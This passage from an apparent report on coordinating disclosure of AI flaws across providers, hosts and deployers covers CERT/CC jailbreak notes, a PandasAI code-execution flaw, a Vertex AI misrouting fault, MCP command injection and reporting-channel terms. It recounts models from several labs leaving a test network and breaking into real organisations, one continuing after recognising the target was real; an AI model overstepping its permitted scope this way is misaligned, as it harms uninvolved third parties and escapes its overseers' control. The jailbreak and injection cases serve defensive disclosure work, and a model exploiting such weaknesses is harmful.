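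*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists ways a host may change a model without renaming it. The host may compress the model to save money, fine-tune it, add safety filters, rewrite prompts, or send some requests to a related model. So if the input doesn't trigger the flaw through a second host, that host may be running something different.

*Token Arena* (2026) scores how closely a host's outputs match those of the original provider on 1,024 prompts, and labels hosts as faithful, drifted or modified. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a host secretly answers some requests with a different model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When another model answered a tenth of the requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the researcher has to run a genuine copy of the model for comparison, which is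 impossible for a closed model.

The provider may also change the model between tests. If an input works on one host on Monday and fails on another on Thursday, the two hosts may differ, or the provider may have added a filter in between. It helps to run all the tests on one day, request a dated version of the model where possible, and repeat the first test at the end.

A company's terms of use may forbid such tests. The researcher in our example has already tried the input on the hotel group's and the parcel company's assistants, which may have broken their terms and could have exposed their customers' data. Using a test assistant with invented customers avoids exposing real data and usually avoids breaking terms of use, though the model provider has terms too. If the only way to find out is to test someone else's live product, the researcher can ask that company, the provider or a coordinator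 to run the test.

### Fixes that change the product, and products that miss the fix

When a provider repairs a model, it also changes the model for customers who were happy with it. Suppose the provider in our example retrains its model to be stricter about whose booking it discusses. The airline's assistant might then refuse to help a parent who has booked seats for the whole family. A new filter might block an angry complaint because it looks like an attack. Some of the instructions the airline wrote for the old model may also work less well on the new one.

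To avoid such surprises, a deployer can "pin" a version by requesting the model under a dated name that always refers to the same release. The alternative is a general name, which the provider moves to newer releases over time. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats use of the general name as a programming fault, because the weights, hidden instructions and safety filters behind it can all change without notice. Pinning conflicts with FIRST's advice to stay on the version the supplier recommends. An airline that pins its model avoids unexpected changes but may also miss the repair.

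In the March example, an airline that had pinned the old version would still be affected when the provider made the flaw public a week after the repair.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly such an airline would switch after a safety fix, but Kim studied what developers do when a provider retires a model. Kim collected changes to public code on GitHub in which developers moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Of the late changes, 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months.

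Only some of the late developers had a broken product. In a sample that two people checked by hand, 40% of the late changes were repairs to live products that had broken, and 45% were planned changes with no mention of breakage. An airline might also be more careful than a typical GitHub project. But a retired model is hard to ignore because it stops answering, while a model with a security flaw still answers baggage questions as well as before. Without a clear notice, the airline would have less reason to switch than these developers had.

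Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's warning that it would shut down one of its services, 13% of changes were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's retirements, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice. The services differed in other ways, so the length of notice may not explain the whole gap. A provider also can't wait a year to repair a flaw that attackers could find tomorrow. For a hosted model, it could immediately put a filter around the old version and set a withdrawal date, which it should probably not move. When Google postponed one retirement by two months, Kim found no rush to switch before either date.

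Customers who have pinned a version need to know that they must switch and which versions contain the fix. Customers who use the general name get the fix automatically, but they need to know when the model will change and what might behave differently, so they can test their products. Otherwise, the airline's staff could spend a week looking for a fault in their own instructions. Many customers won't notice a change in behaviour on their own, since only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's study mentioned any kind of test suite.

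Email alone may not be enough. Kim found that some developers learned of a model's retirement only when their product failed, and notes that emailing the account holder doesn't help when the account belongs to a contractor. Kim suggests adding a warning to the model's technical responses, where the deployer's software can record it. A provider could do the same for a version with a known flaw, but this would work only if someone at the deployer reads the logs.

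### Model inventories and AI bills of materials

Working out whom to notify would be easier if companies recorded which models they use. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also covers models, training data, licences and related documents, in a form that other software can read.

The public information behind these lists is still incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a large public repository. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every bill had the model's name and version, but only 39% listed any training data, and just 211 had a meaningful description of the model. The tool can only collect what a model's publisher has posted, so a finder can't rely on these bills to trace which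 models learned from the same data, as the DeepSeek descendants did.

A finder or provider needs to know which products depend on a model, but even a complete bill of materials lists only one product's components. To find those products, somebody has to hold the bills of many companies and search them. A coordinator could do this if companies were willing to share their bills, but a searchable list of who uses which model would also be very useful to attackers.

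Dependence on a model doesn't prove that a product has the flaw, either. A standard bill might show that the airline and a rival use the same version of the same model, but not that the rival's assistant can open only one booking at a time. It would also omit a filter that the cloud company added last week. If it gives only the model's general name, it doesn't identify the version running on the day of an attack.

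An internal inventory is more useful to the airline because the airline can include these details without publishing them. For each assistant, it could record the model and version, the host, the data the assistant can access, and who can switch it off. The inventory would then contain most of the information that developers told Longpre and colleagues they need in a report, although most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

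A first version need not take long to make. In Kim's study, 94% of the changes involved editing program code, because developers had written the model's name directly into it. A company can already search its code for those names. Kim proposes an automatic check that compares them with providers' lists of retiring models. The same check could cover versions with known flaws if providers published a list of them. But the check would find nothing if the airline had bought a finished assistant from a chatbot company. The airline would then have to ask the chatbot company which model it uses, and the contract should preferably require the company to answer and to report any change.

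## Disclosure cases that involved several AI companies

The airline's inventory is useful only if someone tells the airline which model or component has a flaw. In the public records of seven cases from 2020 to 2026, the finder or coordinator usually told the company that could change the faulty part, if such a company existed. Companies with products built on that part rarely appear in these records.

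### A flaw without an owner

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163, about classifiers that an attacker can fool with a deliberately altered input. Householder and three colleagues wrote the note. They credited no one with finding the flaw and referred readers to surveys of a research field that was already more than ten years old.

CERT/CC notified nobody because, it said, the note was generic and described no specific instance of the problem. It also said that companies tend not to disclose which algorithms they use, so any list of affected vendors would have been largely guesswork. Tesla was an obvious company to notify about one of the note's examples, in which researchers made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes on a closed road in 2019. But listing only Tesla might have suggested that other carmakers were unaffected.

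The note has a severity score of zero, and every component of the score is blank, presumably because the harm depends on what a classifier is used for. A company that sorts notices by score would have put this one last.

CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It recommended testing models against known attacks, protecting the system around the model, and training models on altered inputs, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. This advice was for whoever builds or runs a classifier, and CERT/CC could reach those people only by publishing it. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a thought experiment about giving such flaws CVE numbers, describes the same problem. Academic researchers know about flaws in algorithms but have no clear way to communicate with the organisations that run the affected systems. CERT/CC later asked in its disclosure guide whom it could have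 coordinated with, and it still could not name anyone.

### One provider in January, seven in April

Dave Kuszmar discovered a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to give instructions for making weapons or drugs. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published VU#733789 on 30 January 2025, 45 days later. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that the coordinator reproduced the problem several times. ChatGPT removed the request for breaking its usage policies but still answered it.

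CERT/CC states that OpenAI mitigated the flaw but doesn't describe what OpenAI changed. It quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust. Yet the vendor entry in the same note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and records no statement. OpenAI may have emailed its statement instead of entering it in CERT/CC's case system. "Unknown" and "no statement" in these entries therefore don't prove that a company stayed silent.

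The note concerns ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. Other companies were paying to use the same model in their own products, and they could not have learned from the note whether those products were affected or whether the mitigation covered them. A filter around ChatGPT would not necessarily protect an assistant on an airline's website.

Kuszmar's next report involved many more companies, describing a jailbreak that worked on eight services. A second finder, Jacob Liddle, reported another that worked on seven of them. Both jailbreaks used almost exactly the same wording on each service they affected. CERT/CC published them together, as a horizontal case in its terms, under VU#667211 on 25 April 2025. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) rates each jailbreak as low in severity on its own but warns that the systemic weakness raises the risk.

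| Company | CERT/CC notified it on | Days before publication | Status, first jailbreak | Status, second jailbreak | Statement in the vendor entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Unknown | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
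| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | – | – | – |

CERT/CC doesn't explain why Meta and X heard later than the others. It may have needed longer to find a contact at those companies, or someone may have tested their chatbots later. X's 17 days are only three days longer than the two weeks of silence that CERT/CC uses in its test for whether a vendor is non-responsive.

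CERT/CC writes that various affected vendors provided statements and altered their services, but it doesn't say which ones. It is therefore unclear from the note whether Google, for example, repaired its model, added a filter or did nothing.

DeepSeek's entry is the only informative one, but it is misleading. The note's text lists DeepSeek among the services that both jailbreaks affect, while the vendor entry marks it "not affected" by the first. In its statement, DeepSeek argues that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and that nothing leaked because the model had made up the "internal parameters" in the finder's example. The company doesn't deny that the jailbreak works, and it promises to keep improving the model's protections. The dispute would not matter under the broad definition of a flaw that Longpre and colleagues use, since a jailbreak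 breaks the provider's safety policy either way.

The disagreement also affects the version of the note that CERT/CC publishes for security software to read. That format allows only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected", so it omits the six companies whose status is unknown. The only vendor it lists is DeepSeek, as "known not affected". A deployer that relied on such software would therefore find no company listed as affected, even though the note describes eight affected services.

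CERT/CC listed no application deployer as a vendor. The closest to a deployer is Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant relied largely on OpenAI's models. Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no vendor entry. Even without an entry, Microsoft may have heard from OpenAI or the finders.

The airline would have gained little from reading the note on the day it came out. It would have learned that its model was probably affected, whichever large provider had trained it, but the note contains no advice for deployers. That omission may not have mattered much for these jailbreaks. An assistant that explained how to make drugs would embarrass the airline but wouldn't reveal anyone's booking, and the airline's only obvious mitigation was to switch the assistant off.

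### A library between the model and the product

PandasAI, a free software library from the company SinaptikAI, lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary language. The library passes the question to a language model, which writes a short program to find the answer, and the library then runs that program. NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that attacks AI systems to test them, found that anyone with access to the chat prompt could get the library to run code of their choosing. An attacker could then take over the system running the library.

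PandasAI can use OpenAI's models or similar ones. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) attributes the problem to the library's implicit trust in the code a model returns. Switching models would not have removed that trust. A model provider could have trained its model to refuse some malicious requests, but the library would still have run the code produced by any that got through. SinaptikAI was therefore the right company to notify, even though the attack went through the model.

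CERT/CC reserved a CVE number for the flaw on 9 December 2024, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). It published VU#148244 on 11 February 2025, at least 64 days after learning of the problem. By then SinaptikAI had released a sandbox that isolates the code the library runs, and a security setting with the levels "standard", "advanced" and "none".

SinaptikAI could not install the new version or choose a level for the library's users, so each company had to do both itself. CERT/CC wrote to companies that used Log4j, but the vendor section of this note is empty, so there is no sign that it did the same for PandasAI. CERT/CC did identify the vulnerable versions (2.4.3 and earlier), which it could not do in either of the jailbreak notes. If the airline's analysts had used PandasAI to query the booking database, the airline could have searched its software inventory for the library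 and secured it that afternoon without knowing anything about the model.

### A fault in the hosting platform

Vertex AI is Google's service for renting models, both its own and other companies'. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that the service was sometimes delivering one customer's response to another. The cause was in Google's internal proxies, which pass requests and responses along. The fault affected hosted models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and AI21, as well as some models that customers had installed themselves. Google's Gemini models were not affected.

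Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) gives the time of each repair. Google fixed the service for Anthropic's models early on 26 September and for everything else by the evening of 28 September. It published the bulletin on 21 October, 23 days after the last repair, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. In December 2024, Google had also repaired a weakness in the Gemini service before publishing a notice that required no action from customers. That weakness could let data out of a customer's protected network.

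This order makes sense for a fault that only the host can repair, and it matches the first preference on Householder's list. Customers could not have fixed the fault themselves, even with earlier notice. They could have moved to another host for a few days, but few companies could have arranged that faster than Google repaired the fault.

Customers still had reason to want more information. Google told them they had no action to take "to prevent the unintended behavior", which doesn't help a company find out what had already happened. If the airline had rented Claude through Vertex AI, a reply with a passenger's booking details might have gone to a stranger. The bulletin describes the number of misdirected responses as limited, but it doesn't give the date the fault began or a way for customers to check whether they were affected. Google may have contacted affected customers separately.

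People could also easily have blamed the wrong company for the fault. A passenger who saw someone else's answer would complain to the airline, and the airline might suspect the model. If the airline or a researcher found the same symptom in a second company's model on Vertex AI, the fault could look like a weakness common to several providers. Testing both models through a different host would have pointed to Google.

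### A supplier that called the behaviour intended

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it and maintains its official software development kits. In 2026 the security company OX Security reported that these kits could let an attacker run commands on the machine running a product built with them. This can happen when a developer lets untrusted input reach the settings that determine which program the kit starts.

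According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX repeatedly recommended changes to Anthropic, which declined and called the behaviour "expected". Anthropic regarded the design as a secure default and checking the input as the developer's job. OX then told Anthropic it planned to publish, and Anthropic did not object. This account comes from OX, which found the problem and sells a product that detects it.

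Both sides have a reasonable argument. The kits are meant to start programs, and many ordinary programming tools are equally dangerous if a developer feeds them input from strangers. A restriction might also break products that depend on the present behaviour. However, OX found the same mistake in many separate projects, which suggests that the design makes the mistake easy. OX proposed that the kits should start only programs on an approved list. It claims this would instantly protect every downstream project, but developers download the kits, so each project would still have to adopt the new version.

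If OX is right, the supply chain is vertical and Anthropic should write the fix, whereas Anthropic's position implies that many developers have made the same mistake independently and each has to correct its own product. A finder can't settle that dispute, and OX made more than 30 separate disclosures to downstream projects without waiting for it to be resolved. CERT/CC's card for a vendor that declines doesn't include this step.

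OX's table lists ten products with a CVE number, though two of them share the same number, which is probably an error. At the time of publication, the developers of three (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) had patched their products. One other product is marked "warning", and the remaining six are marked only "reported". The three patches show that downstream projects could protect themselves without a change from Anthropic. A response rate can't be calculated from the table, because it covers only about a third of the disclosures.

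Private notice also did not reach most of the affected developers. OX estimates that the problem affected more than 200 open-source projects. Most of their developers, and most companies that run those projects inside their own products, probably learned of it from the publication, if at all. OX did publish advice that such companies could use immediately, including keeping these services off the public internet and running them in a sandbox.

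This flaw was in connecting software, not a model, but a model provider could easily give the same answer about the airline's assistant. It might say that the model is supposed to follow instructions in the text it reads, and that the airline should not have given it access to every booking. The researcher would then have to write to the airline, the hotel group and the parcel company separately, as OX did, or persuade a coordinator to do it.

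### One testing firm and four AI companies

The firm Irregular tests the hacking abilities of AI models before their release. In its exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The exercises are supposed to stay inside a simulated network. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic and Google reached the internet from Irregular's tests and broke into real organisations, and OpenAI and Meta later reported similar incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to internet access that was unintentionally available.

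The problem arose in testing, and the four companies shared a supplier, not a flawed model. The case is still relevant because several AI companies needed to hear about the same problem, and we know roughly when each one heard.

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the companies in late July. But Anthropic, one of the four, found its own incidents and then told Irregular, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

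| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces a separate incident, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the model repository Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests, halts them and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
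| Late July | Irregular notifies Meta and Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents from May |

Irregular privately notified OpenAI two days after Anthropic contacted it, according to OpenAI (2026) in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular and promised a full review, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC article. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the firm had notified all the relevant companies in late July.

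Public notice took seven weeks because each company decided for itself when to speak. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that Meta made its announcement on a Wednesday, six days after Anthropic's. The statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) compares the incident to those at other companies. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had known about its incidents since the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them on the day the Wall Street Journal reported them.

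This staggered publication probably did less harm than it would have if the flaw had been in a shared model. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the firm corrected the configuration the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Anthropic's publication therefore gave attackers nothing to use against Google or Meta.

The case also supports publication in one respect, because one company's announcement led a competitor to look for a similar problem, which did not happen for years with httpoxy. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had published the Hugging Face incident, and it found break-ins that the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected. *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (Wright, 2026) suggests that these might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Private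 notice was still necessary, since OpenAI and Meta learned of their own incidents from Irregular.

The organisations that the models broke into were in a worse position than any of the AI companies, because they had no part in the tests and no reason to expect an attack. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it counted as affected and was still trying to contact the third. In another incident, its model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that Anthropic counts among the three. Anthropic also told the registry's operators, but it does not mention the owners of the other 14 systems in its account.

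Google said it made sure all three affected organisations knew and that the incidents caused them no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). OpenAI also reported that the affected third parties had been notified. None of the AI companies named the organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a fictional target that happened to share a name with a real company or website, and outsiders can't tell whether it was the same one each time.

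The shared environment doesn't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while a newer research model stopped. The incidents therefore revealed something about a provider's own model as well as its supplier. But someone who knew only that models from four companies had behaved the same way might have reported a common weakness in the models and missed the network setting behind all the incidents. The Vertex AI fault could have caused a similar mistake. A finder who sees the same symptom in several companies' models should check whether they share a host, a library or a test environment before writing to each provider.

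Afterwards, Irregular added safeguards and began writing a paper on how to run such tests securely. Wright reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber-security tests of its unreleased models. OpenAI promised clearer procedures for notifying others of incidents, and an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute had given it a further reason to do so. On 28 July the institute stopped a test in which models from OpenAI and another company had acted outside the permitted network, and it told OpenAI six days later. That problem had a different cause, because the institute had allowed internet access on purpose.

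### Cases that leave no record

On 7 August, a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The firm would not go into further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already notified Google by then. An account of the case compiled in August would have listed only three companies, and Google's involvement might still be unknown to the public if the Wall Street Journal had not learned of it.

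Few AI cases reach CERT/CC's public list. Of the 15 vulnerability notes CERT/CC published between 14 January and 11 July 2025, four concerned AI: the two jailbreak notes, the one on PandasAI, and one on PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. Only VU#667211 involved several model providers. Researchers with flaws involving several developers approached Longpre and colleagues multiple times, so the low count is not good evidence that such flaws are rare. Some finders may never have contacted CERT/CC, and CERT/CC may have closed some cases without publishing a note.

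Whether a case becomes public depends partly on who benefits from publishing it. OX Security had a product to promote, and finders such as Kuszmar get credit in CERT/CC's notes. A provider that adds a filter and thanks the finder privately has much less reason to publish. Contracts can also keep cases private. Outside evaluators are well placed to notice a flaw shared by several companies' models, because they test models from more than one provider. But Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what these evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

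The public cases could make providers seem either more or less responsive than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that finders report 40 flaws, and providers fix 30 and ignore ten, or a quarter. If frustrated finders publish eight of the ignored reports and only four of the repairs become public, providers would appear to ignore two thirds of reports. But if most finders give up when nobody answers, the record might contain two ignored reports and 18 repairs, and providers would appear to ignore only a tenth. Nobody can tell from the public cases alone which version is closer to the truth.

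These cases show that notifying several companies can work, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. CERT/CC contacted seven competing providers about one flaw, although it took 33 days from the first notice to the last. OX got some downstream projects to act after the upstream supplier had refused. To learn how often such efforts succeed, we would also need the cases that nobody wrote up. A coordinator could help without revealing any flaws by publishing yearly totals: how many AI reports it received, how many companies it contacted about each, how many of those answered, and how many cases it closed without a public note. The SEI could start with the reports it receives through the new FLARE-AI form.

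## Surveys of AI reporting channels and their terms

Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form after comparing 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws. Anthropic and Google each run one of these channels and OpenAI runs two. The other eight belong to coordinators, government agencies, incident databases and similar bodies. These are the channels that people in the field discuss most, so the comparison provides little information about smaller AI companies.

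### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Only three of the 12 reporting channels let a finder stay anonymous: Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Nine allow public disclosure. Eight have a process for sharing reports with other parties, such as affected vendors or governments. The number of fields ranges from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems.

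The figure for sharing counts systems that have a process for it, whether or not anyone uses that process, so it overstates how much sharing happens. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Each developer's form accepts reports only about that developer's systems, so someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to notify each one.

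A finder reporting the same flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC would have faced 49 to 68 fields in total, about 30 of them compulsory, even with the shorter of OpenAI's two forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some finders will presumably stop after the first form.

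Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has already gone public or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide which cases are urgent. Providers also need it to warn their customers before a flaw becomes public.

The comparison is partly out of date, since Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic closed its form on 7 May 2026, when it moved security reports to a bounty programme that pays finders for some reports (Anthropic, 2026). By then, the rules for the old form excluded adversarial testing of models, and Anthropic asked finders to email jailbreaks to a separate address. The researcher in the airline example therefore couldn't have counted on the anonymity and coordination that Longpre and colleagues recorded for Anthropic.

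Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from coordinators, incident databases, safety and policy organisations, and companies that run bug bounties. Many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for which flaw. Even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.

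People who find flaws wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Some academics thought "developers" was too vague as a category of affected parties and suggested separating companies that develop models from companies that write software using those models.

The airline is an application deployer, not a model provider, and no company seems to have taken part in the consultation mainly as a deployer. The consultation is good evidence of what makes reporting hard for people who find flaws, and of what providers want to receive. It can't show what an airline would need from a report, or whether anyone there would read it.

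### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI lets the finder describe a flaw once and send the description to several organisations. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the finder to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30.

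The finder then names the affected model, and the software suggests recipients, normally including the model's developer, coordinators and incident databases. The finder can change the selection before sending the report, or download it and contact people independently. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy by default, so attackers have no collection of unrepaired flaws to steal. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can convert it to their own system's format.

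In the airline example, the researcher could name two providers if tests had shown the flaw in both their models. If the airline would not say which model it used, the researcher could choose "unknown". The software could not identify the developer without knowing the model, so a coordinator would probably be the most useful recipient.

FLARE-AI reports can go to recipients including CERT/CC, which receives them through VINCE, its online platform for managing disclosure cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts from CERT/CC and the SEI's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report from FLARE-AI. If they think the case warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a vulnerability note. McIlvenny says the purpose is to make sure that third-party integrators and users, as well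 as the tools' vendors, know about the flaw.

An integrator is a company like the airline, so this route includes application deployers, at least in principle. But CERT/CC still has to find them, and FLARE-AI does not give it a way to look up who uses a model. Its April 2025 note on the two jailbreaks listed no deployer as a vendor.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or API dependencies for future work. An API dependency arises when one company's product calls another company's model over the internet, as the airline's assistant does. FLARE-AI can suggest a developer from a model's name. But it has no list of the products that use the model, so it can't suggest the airline, and the researcher would have to write to the airline separately.

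It is also unclear how much people use FLARE-AI. Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, although the design allows for dozens. Nobody seems to have published figures since then on how many reports people have sent or how many organisations accept them. The evidence that the form works comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before. The designers then corrected the confusing terms and missing options that the researchers identified. It is not yet known whether the form leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

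Finders who want the American government to act also need to check where their report goes. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, in September 2026 and require it for all reports to CISA after 17 November. CERT/CC's VINCE would stay open. A report that reaches CERT/CC through FLARE-AI may therefore not count as a report to CISA. CERT/CC accepts pseudonyms on its own form but shares the finder's contact details with vendors unless the finder asks it not to.

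### What providers let a finder tell others

A finder who reports through a provider's programme has to accept the provider's terms, some of which limit who else the finder may tell. In the table, a "universal" jailbreak is one that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests.

| Programme | What it accepts | May the finder tell other model providers? | May the finder tell application deployers? |
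|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological-risk bounty | Universal jailbreaks, from applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Probably only with OpenAI's consent | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | Probably only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get help with hacking from Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Unclear before publication |
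| Anthropic's security bounty | Ordinary security vulnerabilities | Yes, if their services have a similar vulnerability | Unclear before Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Google's AI rewards programme | Some prompt attacks, but no jailbreaks | No programme terms for jailbreaks | No programme terms for jailbreaks |

The two strictest programmes concern weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its biological-risk bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA for the GPT-5.5 round covers all prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

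Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on weapons topics (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Under the confidentiality terms, as reported in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), participants may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without express consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally ambiguous whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to a second provider, so a cautious finder would have to assume that this is not allowed.

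Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anthropic set it up after the American government had reportedly prompted the suspension of Claude Fable 5, days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors.

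Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risk. They may be right, but the programmes also cover different subjects. A company that learns of a new hacking technique can often fix its software, whereas few people could use a published weapons jailbreak to protect themselves.

"Other affected vendors" could include the airline if "vendor" has CERT/CC's meaning, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave use the word for companies that develop models. A finder who wants to warn a deployer under this programme would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

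The terms for ordinary security flaws are also unclear about deployers. Under its old policy, Anthropic encouraged finders to report separately to every affected AI organisation. Under the bounty that replaced it, Anthropic asks finders to wait for its written confirmation before telling a third party or the public about a vulnerability, but lets them report similar vulnerabilities.

Under terms like these, if the researcher told the airline that its assistant had revealed a second test booking, the report would be about the airline's own service. If the researcher also described the input and attributed the problem to a weakness in the provider's model, the letter might disclose the provider's vulnerability to a third party. The old policy supports a generous reading, because it did not cover other companies' systems, for which finders had to follow those companies' own arrangements. The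 researcher could avoid most of the doubt by telling the airline what its assistant does before reporting anything to the provider.

### Providers that do not accept jailbreak reports

Google, by contrast, excludes jailbreaks from its rewards programme. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defined four kinds of prompt attack and accepted reports of three, while it sent reports about harmful content to other channels. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and it relies on the reporting buttons inside its products.

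Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this reason because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. They also tried the buttons, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it. The user gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither channel is much use to a researcher who has found that a certain kind of input makes a model ignore a company's instructions.

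Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SpaceXAI directs finders to a safety email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

A finder who has signed no agreement can tell other companies, as long as the law and the product's terms of use allow it. If the provider ignores the report, the finder has more reason to contact a coordinator and any affected deployers they can identify.

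### The case for confidentiality

The most obvious reason for confidentiality is that a published jailbreak can cause harm until the provider blocks it. Anthropic gave this reason in its old security policy, saying that it supported researchers' right to publish but wanted to coordinate the timing to prevent harm to its services, customers and other parties. OpenAI's page about its biological-risk bounty gives no reason for confidentiality.

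A draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with industry partners, makes the benefit of secrecy explicit. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

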